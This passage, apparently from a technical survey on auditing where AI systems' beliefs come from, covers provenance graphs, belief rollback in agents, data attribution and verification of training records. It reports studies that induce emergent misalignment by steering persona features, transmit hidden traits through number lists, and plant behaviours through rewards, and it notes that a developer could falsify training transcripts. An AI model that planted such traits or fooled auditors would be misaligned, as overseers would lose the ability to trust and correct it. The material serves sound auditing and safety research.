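The arrows between them have fixed labels, which include "used", "was generated by", "was derived from" and "was attributed to", according to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains standards for describing documents. For the Brannock error, the blog and the database entry would be entities, the step in which the assistant read the blog would be an activity, and the assistant would be an agent. The entry "was generated by" the reading step, which "used" the blog, and the entry "was derived from" the blog. The arrows point backwards in time, from a result to its sources.

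Friedman and colleagues built a display of this kind for SHOP3, a conventional planning program that breaks tasks into smaller ones. They extended the planner to record, as it works, which action made another possible and which source supplied each belief. In their example, the goal is to send back a high-resolution image. Two routes lead to it, one flown by an aircraft and the other driven by a rover. The sources include an elevation map and a terrain map. The display shows the sources on the left and the goal on the right, with arrows running through the beliefs and actions in between. When the user points at a type of action in a side panel, the display highlights those actions and fades everything unrelated to them.

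The display also passes confidence values along the arrows. A step that needs several inputs gets the lowest of their confidences, and a step that needs only one of several gets the highest. The elevation map has a confidence of 0.8 and the terrain map 0.2, so the 0.2 spreads through the rover's part of the plan. This rule would give "Capital", whose sources are at 0.5 and 0.6, a confidence of 0.6, whereas Dempster's rule gave it 0.8. An auditor therefore needs to know which rule produced the confidence shown on a graph.

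More useful for an audit is what happens when the user refutes a source. Beforehand, the program works out an "environment" for every node, which is a list of the sets of starting assumptions that would each be enough to support it. In the Veldria table, the environment of "Embassies" is

{Blog, Rule} or {Report, Rule}

To test whether the belief needs a source, the program deletes every set that contains that source. Deleting the sets with "Blog" leaves {Report, Rule}, so the belief survives. Deleting the sets with "Rule" leaves nothing, so the rule is necessary. Deleting the sets with either "Blog" or "Report" also leaves nothing, so the belief needs at least one of the two, although neither is necessary by itself. Copies of the travel blog in training data cause the same difficulty, but with the stored sets the program can find the answer immediately, without retraining.

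### Why "was derived from" need not mean "was caused by"

The accuracy of these answers depends on the accuracy of the arrows. In SHOP3, an arrow reflects a step that the planner needed for its plan, but many other systems draw one whenever a step had access to something. Cheney (2010), in *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, examined a draft standard of this second sort, the Open Provenance Model, which predated PROV and had similar nodes. Its documentation described the arrows as causal. One of its rules automatically adds an arrow marking that x "was derived from" y whenever the same step used y and produced x. Another rule chains the arrows, so that x also derives from whatever y came from.

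Cheney tested these rules by turning the graph into a causal model. Each node has a function that calculates its value from the nodes it depends on. An intervention sets one node to a chosen value, and the model recalculates every node downstream.

Suppose the assistant opens five pages about Veldria in a single step and writes "Brannock is the capital". The rule draws arrows to all five. If the step copies the capital from the blog, changing the other four pages would not affect the entry, so four of the five arrows don't point to causes. Following arrows backwards finds every cause in the graph, but it can also find many things that made no difference.

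Altering one page at a time can also fail, because it would miss both the blog and the report if each was enough on its own to produce the entry. Cheney uses a definition of "actual cause" by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that handles this case. Roughly, the blog is a cause if the entry depends on it under some setting of the other nodes, such as with the report removed. By that definition, the blog and the report are both causes.

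Cheney cites a proof that finding the actual causes in a graph, by this definition, is NP-hard even when every node is only true or false, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large graphs. The rules for adding arrows are fast, so they must be solving an easier problem. Cheney describes the analysis as work in progress and accepts that a different definition of cause could lead to different conclusions.

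The paper also gives a way to judge how much a graph explains. Suppose a program calculates Y = X + 1 and then Z = 2Y. If X is 3, Y is 4 and Z is 8. A graph that stores the values 4 and 8, with no link between them, reproduces this run. But if someone had fixed Y at 10 partway through, Z would have been 20, and the graph would still give 8. Cheney calls a graph a local approximation if it correctly predicts how the run it records would have changed under any such intervention. The graph needn't cover other inputs, which suits an auditor who wants to explain one entry and not the whole assistant.

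A language model's step is hard to describe to that standard because nobody can write down the function that turned five pages into one sentence. The auditor can rerun the step with a page removed, but a model that samples its output may write something different each time, so they would have to run each version many times and compare how often "Brannock" appears.

### Belief lineage in language-model agents

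He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, propose a design for groups of AI agents that run computer infrastructure together. It separates two kinds of memory. All the agents share an evidence log of events and measurements, to which they can add but which they can't change. Each agent also keeps a belief lineage, a graph in which every belief consists of three parts:

- its content, such as "Database-3 has crashed"
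- its justifications, which point to entries in the log or to earlier beliefs
- a timestamp.

Their main example shows why an agent's memory needs such links. A brief network fault makes an agent believe that Database-3 has crashed. The agent shuts the database down and adds a second belief, that Database-3 is being replaced and all traffic should go to Database-1. An operator restores the database, but the agent still has both beliefs in memory, so it shuts the database down again when it resumes work.

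He and Yu therefore add a rollback for beliefs. The program marks the false premise and every belief that descends from it as inactive. Some of these beliefs may also have had good support, so if one still has a valid parent, a language model tries to derive it again from the remaining parents. If a checking program accepts the result, the system stores it as a new belief with new justifications. The old beliefs stay in the graph, so an auditor can still see what the agent believed at the time.

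Unlike truth maintenance, the lineage gives each belief only one set of justifications, so the graph can't show that "Blog" and "Report" were alternatives in the Veldria table. When the auditor withdraws the blog, "Capital" and "Embassies" both become inactive. The model can derive "Capital" again from the report. But the published procedure lets it repair "Embassies" only from "Rule", because it excludes the old "Capital" entry without substituting the new one. The rule alone doesn't lead to Brannock, so "Embassies" will probably be lost, even though the report and the rule still support it. A repair that worked through the graph in order from the sources outwards would avoid this.

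He and Yu tested a prototype in a simulated cloud system with 100 services and five agents based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They injected network faults that led the agents to believe a database had crashed. When they restored only the database, the agents made an average of 6.4 further mistakes per fault, compared with 0.15 when they also rolled back the agents' beliefs.

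The figures come from a single recorded run, and He and Yu present them as an illustration, not validation. They did not keep the exact prompts, the random seed or the fault rate. They also created the faults themselves, so the experiment doesn't test how reliably an operator would recognise the false premise, which is the hard part of most audits.

The justifications in this graph also may not show what caused the agent's actions. The program is meant to extract the part of the prompt that was causally relevant to each action. In the prototype, however, the prompt included a request to extract justifications, so the links appear to rest at least partly on the model's own account of what it used. The design protects the links against later changes, but they could still identify the wrong reason. An auditor could check a sample of links by deleting the cited evidence from the prompt and running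 the step again.

### Dated beliefs about a user

*PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for assistants that talk to the same person over hundreds of turns. It stores beliefs about the user, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, timestamps, and pointers to the turns it came from. It keeps the raw dialogue in a separate store that the program never edits, so an auditor who finds a strange belief can go back to the user's actual words.

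After each turn, the program calculates how surprising the user's message is, given the beliefs it has just retrieved:

surprise = reliability × [λ × difference in meaning + (1 − λ) × contradiction]

The weight λ sets the balance between the two parts. Reliability is high when a few retrieved beliefs clearly match the message best, and low when they all match about equally well. This makes the program cautious when it may have retrieved the wrong beliefs. The score determines what happens next:

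- Up to 0.2, the program raises the confidence of beliefs that the message supports.
- Between 0.2 and 0.6, it stores a new hypothesis, with an initial confidence between 0.5 and 0.7.
- Above 0.6, it stores the message's content as a fact at 0.85 and lowers the confidence of the beliefs it contradicts.

A hypothesis becomes a fact when its confidence reaches 0.8. Suppose a regular coffee drinker mentions ordering tea, and the program stores "prefers tea" at 0.65. If each supporting message closes 30 per cent of the gap between the current confidence and 1, two more mentions of tea raise it to 0.755 and then to about 0.83, making the hypothesis a fact. Hypotheses that receive no further support fade, unless they record something the user explicitly stated. The old belief about coffee loses confidence when a message clearly contradicts it, but it stays in the store.

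An auditor could plot these values against the turns of the conversation to see when a belief changed, which is much more precise than comparing checkpoints. The plot would show less about why it changed, because a language model supplies some of the inputs to the fixed formulas, including how strongly a message supports a belief and how badly it contradicts one. If the confidence in "prefers coffee" halves at turn 212, the auditor can read that turn but can't tell from the stored values why the model rated the contradiction as severe.

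The beliefs also aren't linked to each other. Zhong and colleagues update each one separately, and the arrows in their diagram lead only to the dialogue and to shared topics. If the assistant had concluded from "prefers coffee" that a coffee grinder would make a good birthday present, correcting the first belief would not automatically affect the second, as it would in a truth maintenance system.

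On LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about long conversations, assistants with this memory answered 73.6 per cent correctly using GPT-4o mini and 85.1 per cent using GPT-4.1. The best competing system reached 71.9 and 84.0 per cent. These scores measure only whether the answers are correct. An assistant can answer correctly from a belief that points to the wrong turn of the conversation, so an auditor would need to test the pointers separately.

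### The lineage of a stored skill

Some agents store skills as well as beliefs. He and Yu cite Voyager, a 2023 agent that collects reusable programs and feedback from its environment. A skill stored as a program is much easier to inspect than one in a model's weights, because the auditor can read it, run it and compare it with earlier versions.

Suppose the assistant has a stored program for looking up capital cities and has rewritten it several times. The archive keeps each version with its parent, the change, and its score on a test of 100 countries:

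| Version | Parent | Change | Score | Answer for Veldria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Looks in an encyclopaedia | 71 | None |
| 2 | 1 | Searches government websites if that fails | 84 | Maren |
| 3 | 2 | Searches the whole web and takes the first result | 91 | Brannock |
| 4 | 2 | Also accepts old names for countries | 86 | Maren |
| 5 | 3 | Saves earlier answers to work faster | 91 | Brannock |

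The auditor starts with version 5, which the assistant now uses, and follows its parents back through 3 and 2 to 1. Version 4 is on a side branch, so it can't have contributed. From the scores alone, each step on the way to version 5 would seem to have helped or done no harm. The last column, which the auditor fills in by running the old versions, shows that the error first appeared in version 3. The auditor could then undo only the change made in version 3, leaving the rest of version 5 as it is, and check whether the answer returns to Maren.

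Stored programs often call other stored programs, so the auditor should draw these links too. If a trip-planning program calls the one for capitals, it inherits the error without any change to its own code, so its own history would show nothing wrong.

Running an old version now may not reproduce what it did then, because websites change and the program may call a language model that the developer has since replaced. Cheney notes more generally that the computing environment is in effect another input, one that nobody can record completely. For the capitals program, the auditor would at least want saved copies of the search results and the name and version of the model.

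### Graphs drawn by questioning the model

An auditor can also draw a belief graph for a model that has no explicit memory. The auditor asks the model whether Brannock is Veldria's capital, which statements would support or contradict this, whether each of those is true, and how they are related. A program turns the answers into nodes and arrows. If the model accepts that Brannock is the capital, that parliaments sit in capitals, and that Veldria's parliament sits in Maren, the graph shows a contradiction. A solver can then look for the smallest change that removes it, giving more weight to the answers the model is more confident in.

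An elicited graph can look just like a provenance graph, but its arrows have a different meaning. In a logged provenance graph, an arrow from "Capital" to "Report" records a step that happened at a certain time. In an elicited graph, it means that the model, when asked today, treats the report as a reason to believe that Brannock is the capital. The model may have learned the claim from the blog without ever training on the report. The elicited graph therefore contains no learning events, and its dates are those of the questions.

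An auditor can compare an assistant's database with the graph elicited from its model. If the database gives Maren as the capital and its log shows a good source, but the elicited graph gives Brannock, the auditor knows that the model's weights and the database differ.

### What the log leaves out

An auditor tracing a wrong answer will usually find that the assistant retrieved the "Brannock" entry shortly before answering. Because the model can also answer from its weights, the auditor should replay the conversation with and without the entry. If the assistant answers "Brannock" in 49 of 50 replays with the entry and in 20 of 50 without it, the entry made the error much more likely, but deleting it would not eliminate the error.

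The weights may also have influenced the entry. Perhaps the assistant opened ten pages, nine of which named Maren, and stored the claim from the only one that named Brannock, a blog. The log would show an arrow to the blog whether the assistant got the name there or already favoured Brannock and picked the page that agreed. To find out which happened, the auditor could swap the two names on all ten pages and repeat the step. If the assistant now stores Maren, it was following the blog. If it stores Brannock again, the belief probably came from the weights, and the auditor has to search the training data with the methods for tracing weights.

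Developers also have to decide where a record stops. Cheney describes two extremes. One is to save the program and its inputs, which allows a rerun but explains little to anyone who can't debug the program. The other is to save everything that happened, which has no natural limit. Most systems fall somewhere in between, often without their developers explaining the choice. Friedman and colleagues, for instance, trace a plan to its sources, but at the time they did not trace the origins of the planner's own rules. In the Veldria table, "Rule" has no history either. If it were wrong, the auditor would see that "Embassies" depends on it, but not who wrote it or on what grounds.

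A more complete record makes the graph more crowded. If every belief rests on three others and the chain is six steps deep, a single answer can have 1,092 ancestors. The number of environments, or sets sufficient to support a belief, can grow even faster. A belief that needs ten things, each with two alternative sources, has 1,024 of them. Friedman and colleagues left some elements out of the published picture of their plan to keep it simple, even though the plan had only one goal. To reduce the volume, He and Yu have agents send each other only the beliefs that a filter classes as essential. If a justification is missing, the receiving agent requests it from the sender, but the sender doesn't include the intermediate reasoning.

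The auditor can thin out the graph by testing which parents affected the wrong answer. They start with only its direct parents, replay the step without each parent and then without each pair, and hide any parent that makes no difference alone or in a pair. Repeating this one level at a time leaves a much smaller graph, in which every remaining arrow has passed a causal test. With three parents per belief, each level takes six altered replays per belief, or 300 if the auditor runs each version 50 times. That is practical for one disputed answer, but not for every entry in a large memory.

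## Why can a convincing trace be wrong?

An auditor can test the important arrows in a provenance graph by replaying single steps of an assistant's log, which takes little compute. Testing the source of a belief held in a model's weights takes far more, so the auditor often has to rely on a chain of separate findings, such as that a feature produces the behaviour and that certain documents activate the feature. Such a chain can lead to the wrong cause even if the influence estimates are accurate and no map distorts the data.

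### From a feature back to its documents

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced one of these chains to its end. Earlier research had linked emergent misalignment to persona features, which are directions in a model's activity that each correspond to a type of character, such as a villain. Models seem to acquire these features in pretraining, and the researchers wanted to know which documents they come from.

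Researchers fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and a second version of each on good advice about the same subject. They ran both versions on 44 prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to measure the average strength of every feature. Subtracting one average from the other removes changes that any medical or legal text would cause. They then took the 200 features that had grown most for each subject and chose around 30 per model whose descriptions mentioned things like manipulation, sarcasm or attempts to make a model ignore its rules.

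To test whether these features affect behaviour, they steered the well-behaved models by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activity at every token. A judge model rated 240 answers to open questions, counting an answer as misaligned only if it was both harmful and reasonably coherent. About a fifth of the chosen features produced misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant raised the misalignment rate to 62 per cent, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Features picked at random from the same 200 almost never produced misalignment. Steering in the opposite direction made misaligned models behave better, reducing the rate to about 1 per cent in the best cases.

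The developers of these models haven't published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues instead searched one million web documents from the Olmo 3 training mix, spread equally over 24 topics. They ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The top documents included fan pages about fictional villains, accounts of coercive control and abuse, and sarcastic political blogs. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for a feature, that feature grew stronger in 21 of the 23 cases.

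By this point the trace looks convincing. Villain pages strengthen a villain feature, and the villain feature produces villainous answers, so an auditor might conclude that villain pages produce villainous answers. Vetter and colleagues tested this for three features by turning the best documents into pairs of a prompt and an answer and fine-tuning on them. In one version, GPT-4o mini only tidied up the human-written text. In another, it used each document as a theme and wrote a new question and answer. The results for Gemma 3, all at the same learning rate, were:

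| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 35.0% |
| Retrieved documents, tidied up | 4.6% |
| New pairs based on the retrieved documents | 10.4% |
| New pairs based on random documents | 4.0% |

The tidied documents also made 32 per cent of the answers incoherent, which could have hidden some misalignment. But in a gentler run with 500 documents, only 4 per cent of the answers were incoherent and under 1 per cent were misaligned. The new pairs based on one Gemma model's feature also misaligned the other Gemma model.

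These results show that a document can strengthen a harmful feature without producing the harmful behaviour. This is probably because most of the features grew too little, as only 8 of the 23 ranked among the 200 largest changes. The content also matters, since pairs based on random documents had a weaker effect. It is still unclear whether the synthetic pairs worked because they look like an assistant's answers or because a language model wrote them. Testing human-written questions and answers on the same themes would separate the two explanations.

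They also don't show that the villain pages played no part in the behaviour. Fine-tuning a finished model on 1,000 documents tests whether those documents can change how the assistant behaves, but a very large number of similar pages may have created the villain feature during pretraining. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on synthetic data then attaches this existing character to the assistant's role. If so, the pages were necessary for the feature but not sufficient for the behaviour. The models may also never have trained on these particular pages, because a feature responds to any text that fits it. An auditor who found a "Brannock as a capital" feature would see it respond strongly to the travel blog whether or not the model had learned anything from the blog.

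The direct check would be to leave the documents out of pretraining, which was beyond the team's budget. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a version that needs less computing. They return to a saved checkpoint, edit the relevant documents in the batches that follow, and repeat only that stretch of training. For example, to test whether a model learns a capital from documents that mention both the city and the country, they need only change enough words that the two names no longer appear together. Repeating 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run would take about 1 per cent of the original computing time, so a developer could do this even for a large model.

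A short replay would reveal little about the villain pages, however, because they would be scattered throughout pretraining. For such cases, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) proposes running many experiments inside one pretraining run instead of training a model for each. The experiments must not interfere with one another, so the researchers checked, for example, that text inserted for one didn't contain passages they had removed for another.

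### When several examples are each enough

Suppose the travel blog and a group of news reports are each enough to teach the model that Brannock is the capital. An auditor with unlimited computing time retrains the model four times:

| Training data | Probability of "Brannock" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 | Brannock |
| Without the blog | 0.85 | Brannock |
| Without the reports | 0.85 | Brannock |
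| Without either | 0.10 | Maren |

Removing either the blog or the reports lowers the probability by only 0.05. If these effects simply added up, removing both would leave 0.80, but it actually leaves 0.10. Even a perfectly accurate list of individual effects would therefore make both causes look almost irrelevant. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that choosing the top examples from such a list ignores all interactions between them.

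Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that this can happen even in linear regression, where a program fits a straight line or its equivalent to data. If the data contains c identical copies of an example, then

effect of removing all copies / effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

Here h is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly it pulls the fitted line towards itself. With two copies and a leverage of 0.01, the ratio is 2.02, so adding up the separate effects is nearly right. With a leverage of 0.4, the ratio is 6. Leverage is high when few other examples constrain the same part of the line. A rare fact about Veldria may be a similar case, because little other text would constrain it, though a language model is not a linear regression.

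The opposite error is possible too. Hu and colleagues show that two examples can each have a large effect in the same direction, yet removing both has less effect than removing one. A partial remedy is to remove the example with the highest score, recalculate the remaining scores, and repeat. In the Brannock case, the effect of the news reports would rise from 0.05 to 0.75 once the blog was removed. But the auditor would have to start with the blog, whose first score gives no reason to choose it, and each round needs a new model or a new approximation.

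Another approach is to learn the interactions from many measurements. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) divides the training data into 24 groups and fits a formula that predicts how well a model performs after training on any combination of them. When fitted to 1,024 observations, one version predicted the effect of removing several groups together better than nine other types of formula. A different type was best at predicting the effect of removing a single group, so a formula that does well on one of these tasks may not do well on the other. No developer could pretrain a large model a thousand times to collect this many observations.

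The auditor can manage with fewer runs by removing all the suspected groups, then putting each one back by itself. With five groups, this takes six versions of the training data, compared with 32 for every combination. If the belief disappears when all five are gone and returns when either the blog or the reports are put back alone, each of those two is sufficient. If no group restores the belief alone, it may need two of them together, and the auditor would have to test pairs.

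This only works if the suspected groups include everything that could teach the belief, which is hard to ensure for facts. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text and tried to keep certain facts out of that text. After every sentence that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact was removed, recall was still 30.1 per cent on facts that should not have transferred from English. Removing every sentence about the subject reduced this to 24.4 per cent, close to the English model's 24.1. Removing a similar amount of random text made almost no difference.

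A model can complete a passage word for word even when the passage was removed from its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) removed all training text that shared a short run of words with certain memorised passages, and the retrained models could still complete some of the passages exactly. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the finding with a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

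Retraining can also make text look like the source of a belief it never stated. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that taught their model about Warsaw, it began to answer correctly that Prague is the capital of the Czech Republic, probably because Warsaw was no longer a strong competing answer. A model might likewise stop answering "Brannock" because the removed text had made a rival answer less likely or the town's name more likely in general. The auditor should therefore check how the other answers changed before concluding that the removed text contained the claim.

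A developer could feasibly make the six versions if all the suspected text appeared in fine-tuning or in a short stretch of pretraining. Otherwise, a replay can't remove all the sufficient causes at once, because the checkpoint it starts from has already been trained on earlier copies.

### When the cause looks irrelevant

Experiments on subliminal learning show that an auditor can find the right documents and still not recognise them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on these lists. Although the lists never mentioned cats, the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

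The effect depends on the two models having the same starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from an OLMo teacher and found no transfer. For example, the students chose cats 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent before training. The method of fine-tuning may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The original experiment also worked with OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the phenomenon brittle and finds that traits pass to related traits in consistent clusters, so a test for the teacher's exact preference could miss what the student learned.

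Exact matching and similarity search can't find the cause here, because it shares neither words nor meaning with the behaviour. Influence functions don't depend on meaning, so they might still find it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three models and three animals for each. They scored the number lists, trained students on the highest- or lowest-scoring parts, and asked each student 200 times for its favourite animal. They repeated every condition with ten random seeds.

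EK-FAC worked well for a Qwen model and dogs. Training on the top 30 per cent of the lists had the same effect as training on the full dataset, and students trained on the lowest-scoring lists chose dogs less often than the original model did. For elephants, it separated the lists much less clearly. In three of the nine combinations of model and animal, its ranking of whole lists was no better than chance, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Scores for individual numbers and symbols were more reliable, and for Qwen and dogs the top tenth of these tokens reproduced the full effect.

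A different method usually did even better for individual tokens. It looks for divergence tokens, the places in the lists where teachers with different favourite animals would have written something different. These make up about a tenth of the data, and hiding them from training removes most of the effect. But finding them requires several teachers that differ only in the trait, so the auditor has to know roughly which trait to look for.

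Even a correct trace might not convince anyone. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that human readers can't see the patterns, so someone who traced the behaviour to the right data still wouldn't see how they are related. An auditor shown a list of numbers as the source of "Brannock" would probably assume the tool had failed.

A controlled comparison would expose this mistake. The auditor would fine-tune some copies of the original model on the suspicious lists and others on lists from a teacher without the trait, using several seeds for each. This is practical for a large model because it requires only fine-tuning. The auditor also needs a record of which model generated each dataset, since a shared starting point between teacher and student makes the transfer likely.

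An auditor with no particular trait in mind could examine how the weights changed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits without using the training data, by comparing the student's LoRA weights with directions that represent words in the original model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares the changes that several datasets from the same teacher produce. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 along one direction, and by 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 along another. The uneven direction probably reflects an ordinary skill, such as coding, that some datasets train more than others. The steady one may reflect a trait that the teacher put into everything it wrote. This comparison would miss a trait planted in only one dataset, because it relies on all of them carrying the trait.

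These experiments mostly concern general preferences, and it is unclear whether a specific fact such as "Brannock is the capital of Veldria" could pass from one model to another in this way.

### When another run gives another answer

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce a model that answers "Brannock" in one run and "Maren" in the next. Rare names are especially likely to vary this way. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models trained with different seeds come to agree sooner and more reliably on common words than on rare ones. Larger models also grew more alike late in training, but small ones did not.

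The influence of an example varies too. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) showed this both for estimated influence and for influence measured by actual retraining. In *f-INE* (2025), Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping the order of two images of the same digit. One of these images had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

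They propose treating influence as a statistical test. The auditor trains many models with the blog and many without it, then measures how easily the two sets of results can be told apart. If the results in each set follow a bell curve with the same spread, this depends only on μ, the distance between the two averages divided by the spread.

Suppose the model's score for "Brannock" averages 1.0 with the blog and 0.5 without it, and that both scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. The effect is substantial, with μ equal to 1 in size. If the auditor trains only one model of each kind, the model trained without the blog will still score higher about 24 per cent of the time, leading the auditor to the wrong conclusion. With eight runs of each kind, the average score without the blog would be higher only about 2 per cent of the time.

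An average can still hide a difference that matters. Panda and colleagues imagine one example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 per cent, and another whose removal raises it by 1 per cent in a tenth of runs. The average effects are equal, but a developer who plans to train many models and keep the best should care more about the second. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues therefore try to predict how an example changes the whole range of possible results. Training on the blog, for instance, might leave the average unchanged but turn a set of models that all hesitate between the two towns into one in which half firmly choose Brannock and half firmly choose Maren.

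Measuring μ directly can take hundreds of runs. Panda and colleagues estimate it from a single run by comparing the gradients of batches with and without the example. They used this method on Llama 3.1 8B to find planted examples that had changed the model's opinions. The method uses variation between the steps of one run in place of variation between runs, so an auditor would want to check it against repeated training of a smaller model.

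Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because the model generates its own training data and each run produces different answers. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause. A small Qwen model first saw ten examples that linked the nonsense word "frobnitz" to the reply "QZXBT". During the first 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the program then gave a bonus to some answers containing "QZXBT". In a similar earlier experiment by Nautiyal, removing the rewarded answers reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

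Three runs with identical settings ended with the model giving the planted reply to 100, 40 and 70 per cent of the test prompts. Several gradient methods seemed to locate the cause, succeeding more than four times as often as guessing would. But ranking the training steps by gradient size, without considering the behaviour, did about as well. The training method compares answers within a small group, and the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. The bonus created differences in reward and therefore larger gradients, so the methods had mostly found the steps at which the model learned anything at all.

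Nautiyal then tested whether a method could pick out the individual answers that contained the planted reply, after correcting for how fluent each answer was. It scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a new sample of answers from the second model, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A single experiment could therefore have looked like a success or a failure, depending on the seed and the sample.

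Grouping the training data makes influence rankings slightly more consistent. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) measured how consistent these rankings were across seeds and checkpoints in models for tabular data. The score was 0.85 for individual training tasks and 0.91 for tasks grouped by the process that generated them.

A developer can check for this error by repeating the training. Eight runs with the blog and eight without are realistic for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one seed because of the cost. Their models were tiny by current standards, but the project still took 1,730 GPU-hours. A developer could instead repeat a short stretch of training from one checkpoint with the batches in different orders, but this leaves out all the variation from before that checkpoint.

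How much this matters depends on the question being asked. *MAGIC* (2025) introduced an almost exact method of the same name, which keeps the seed and the data order fixed so that only the data changes. This suits an auditor asking why one deployed model answers "Brannock". A developer deciding whether to delete the blog before training the next model needs to know how the blog affects models in general, and therefore needs results from several seeds.

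### When the records are incomplete or false

All these checks require the auditor to know what the model trained on. A developer might have lost part of the record, left out a dataset bought from another company, or removed something embarrassing. If the travel blog is missing from the files, even an exact method will trace the belief to the next most influential document.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) explains how an auditor could test the record. The developer hands over a training transcript containing the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. The developer must also have fixed the order of the data and stored the random seeds. The auditor can then train from one checkpoint on the data that the transcript lists next, and compare the result with the following checkpoint. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes such a procedure, in which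 the auditor rejects the transcript if the two checkpoints differ too much. The auditor must also check that the first checkpoint is untrained, since the developer could have trained it beforehand on private data.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that replaying everything would take as much computing as the original training, so an auditor of a large model can only test a sample. Suppose the transcript has 100 segments and the auditor replays 20 at random. If five segments are false, the chance of catching at least one is about 68 per cent. If the developer has falsified only the segment with the blog, the chance is 20 per cent. The auditor of the Brannock error can do better because the checkpoints show that the answer changed between steps 40,000 and 41,000. Replaying only those steps would be feasible and would test the part of the record that matters most.

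Rerunning training with the same seed may not reproduce the weights exactly, so the auditor has to allow some difference. One missing document among two million sequences might change the weights by less than that. A successful replay is therefore good evidence that the developer didn't leave out a large dataset, but much weaker evidence that they didn't leave out a single page. To find out how small an omission the replay can detect, the auditor could delete a document from a segment and see whether the replay still passes.

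The verification also requires the developer to trust the auditor. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* assumes that the auditor may see the weights and the training data and will keep them secret, but *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* expects commercial concerns to make developers hesitate. If the developer refuses, an outside auditor can only search a substitute collection, as Vetter and colleagues did. The auditor can then say what kind of text might have taught the model about Brannock, but can't identify the actual text.

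## Do these tools help auditors?

A developer's staff have the records that outside auditors lack. In April 2026, OpenAI published a detailed account of how its staff used such records to learn why its models kept mentioning goblins. The case is trivial, but it shows what people do when they have to trace a real habit.

### The goblin investigation

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI's staff began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include both words. The staff found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The overall number of mentions didn't look alarming, and they didn't investigate further for a few months.

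GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures much more often. This time the staff compared responses by the personality the user had chosen for ChatGPT. One called "Nerdy", whose prompt told the model to be playful with language, produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response in the other styles. If the model had picked up the habit from the internet, the mentions would probably have been spread more evenly across personalities.

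The prompt could explain some of this, but the habit had also grown from one model to the next, so the staff suspected the training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to go through answers the models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers containing either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited.

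This didn't explain why the goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, since the reward applied only when the prompt was present. The staff therefore tracked the rate of mentions with and without the prompt during training. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If the rate with the prompt had tripled from 20 to 60 mentions per thousand answers, for instance, the rate without it might have tripled from 1 to 3. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

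The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers reuse models' answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Staff searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search also led them to "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", which the models overused in the same way, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

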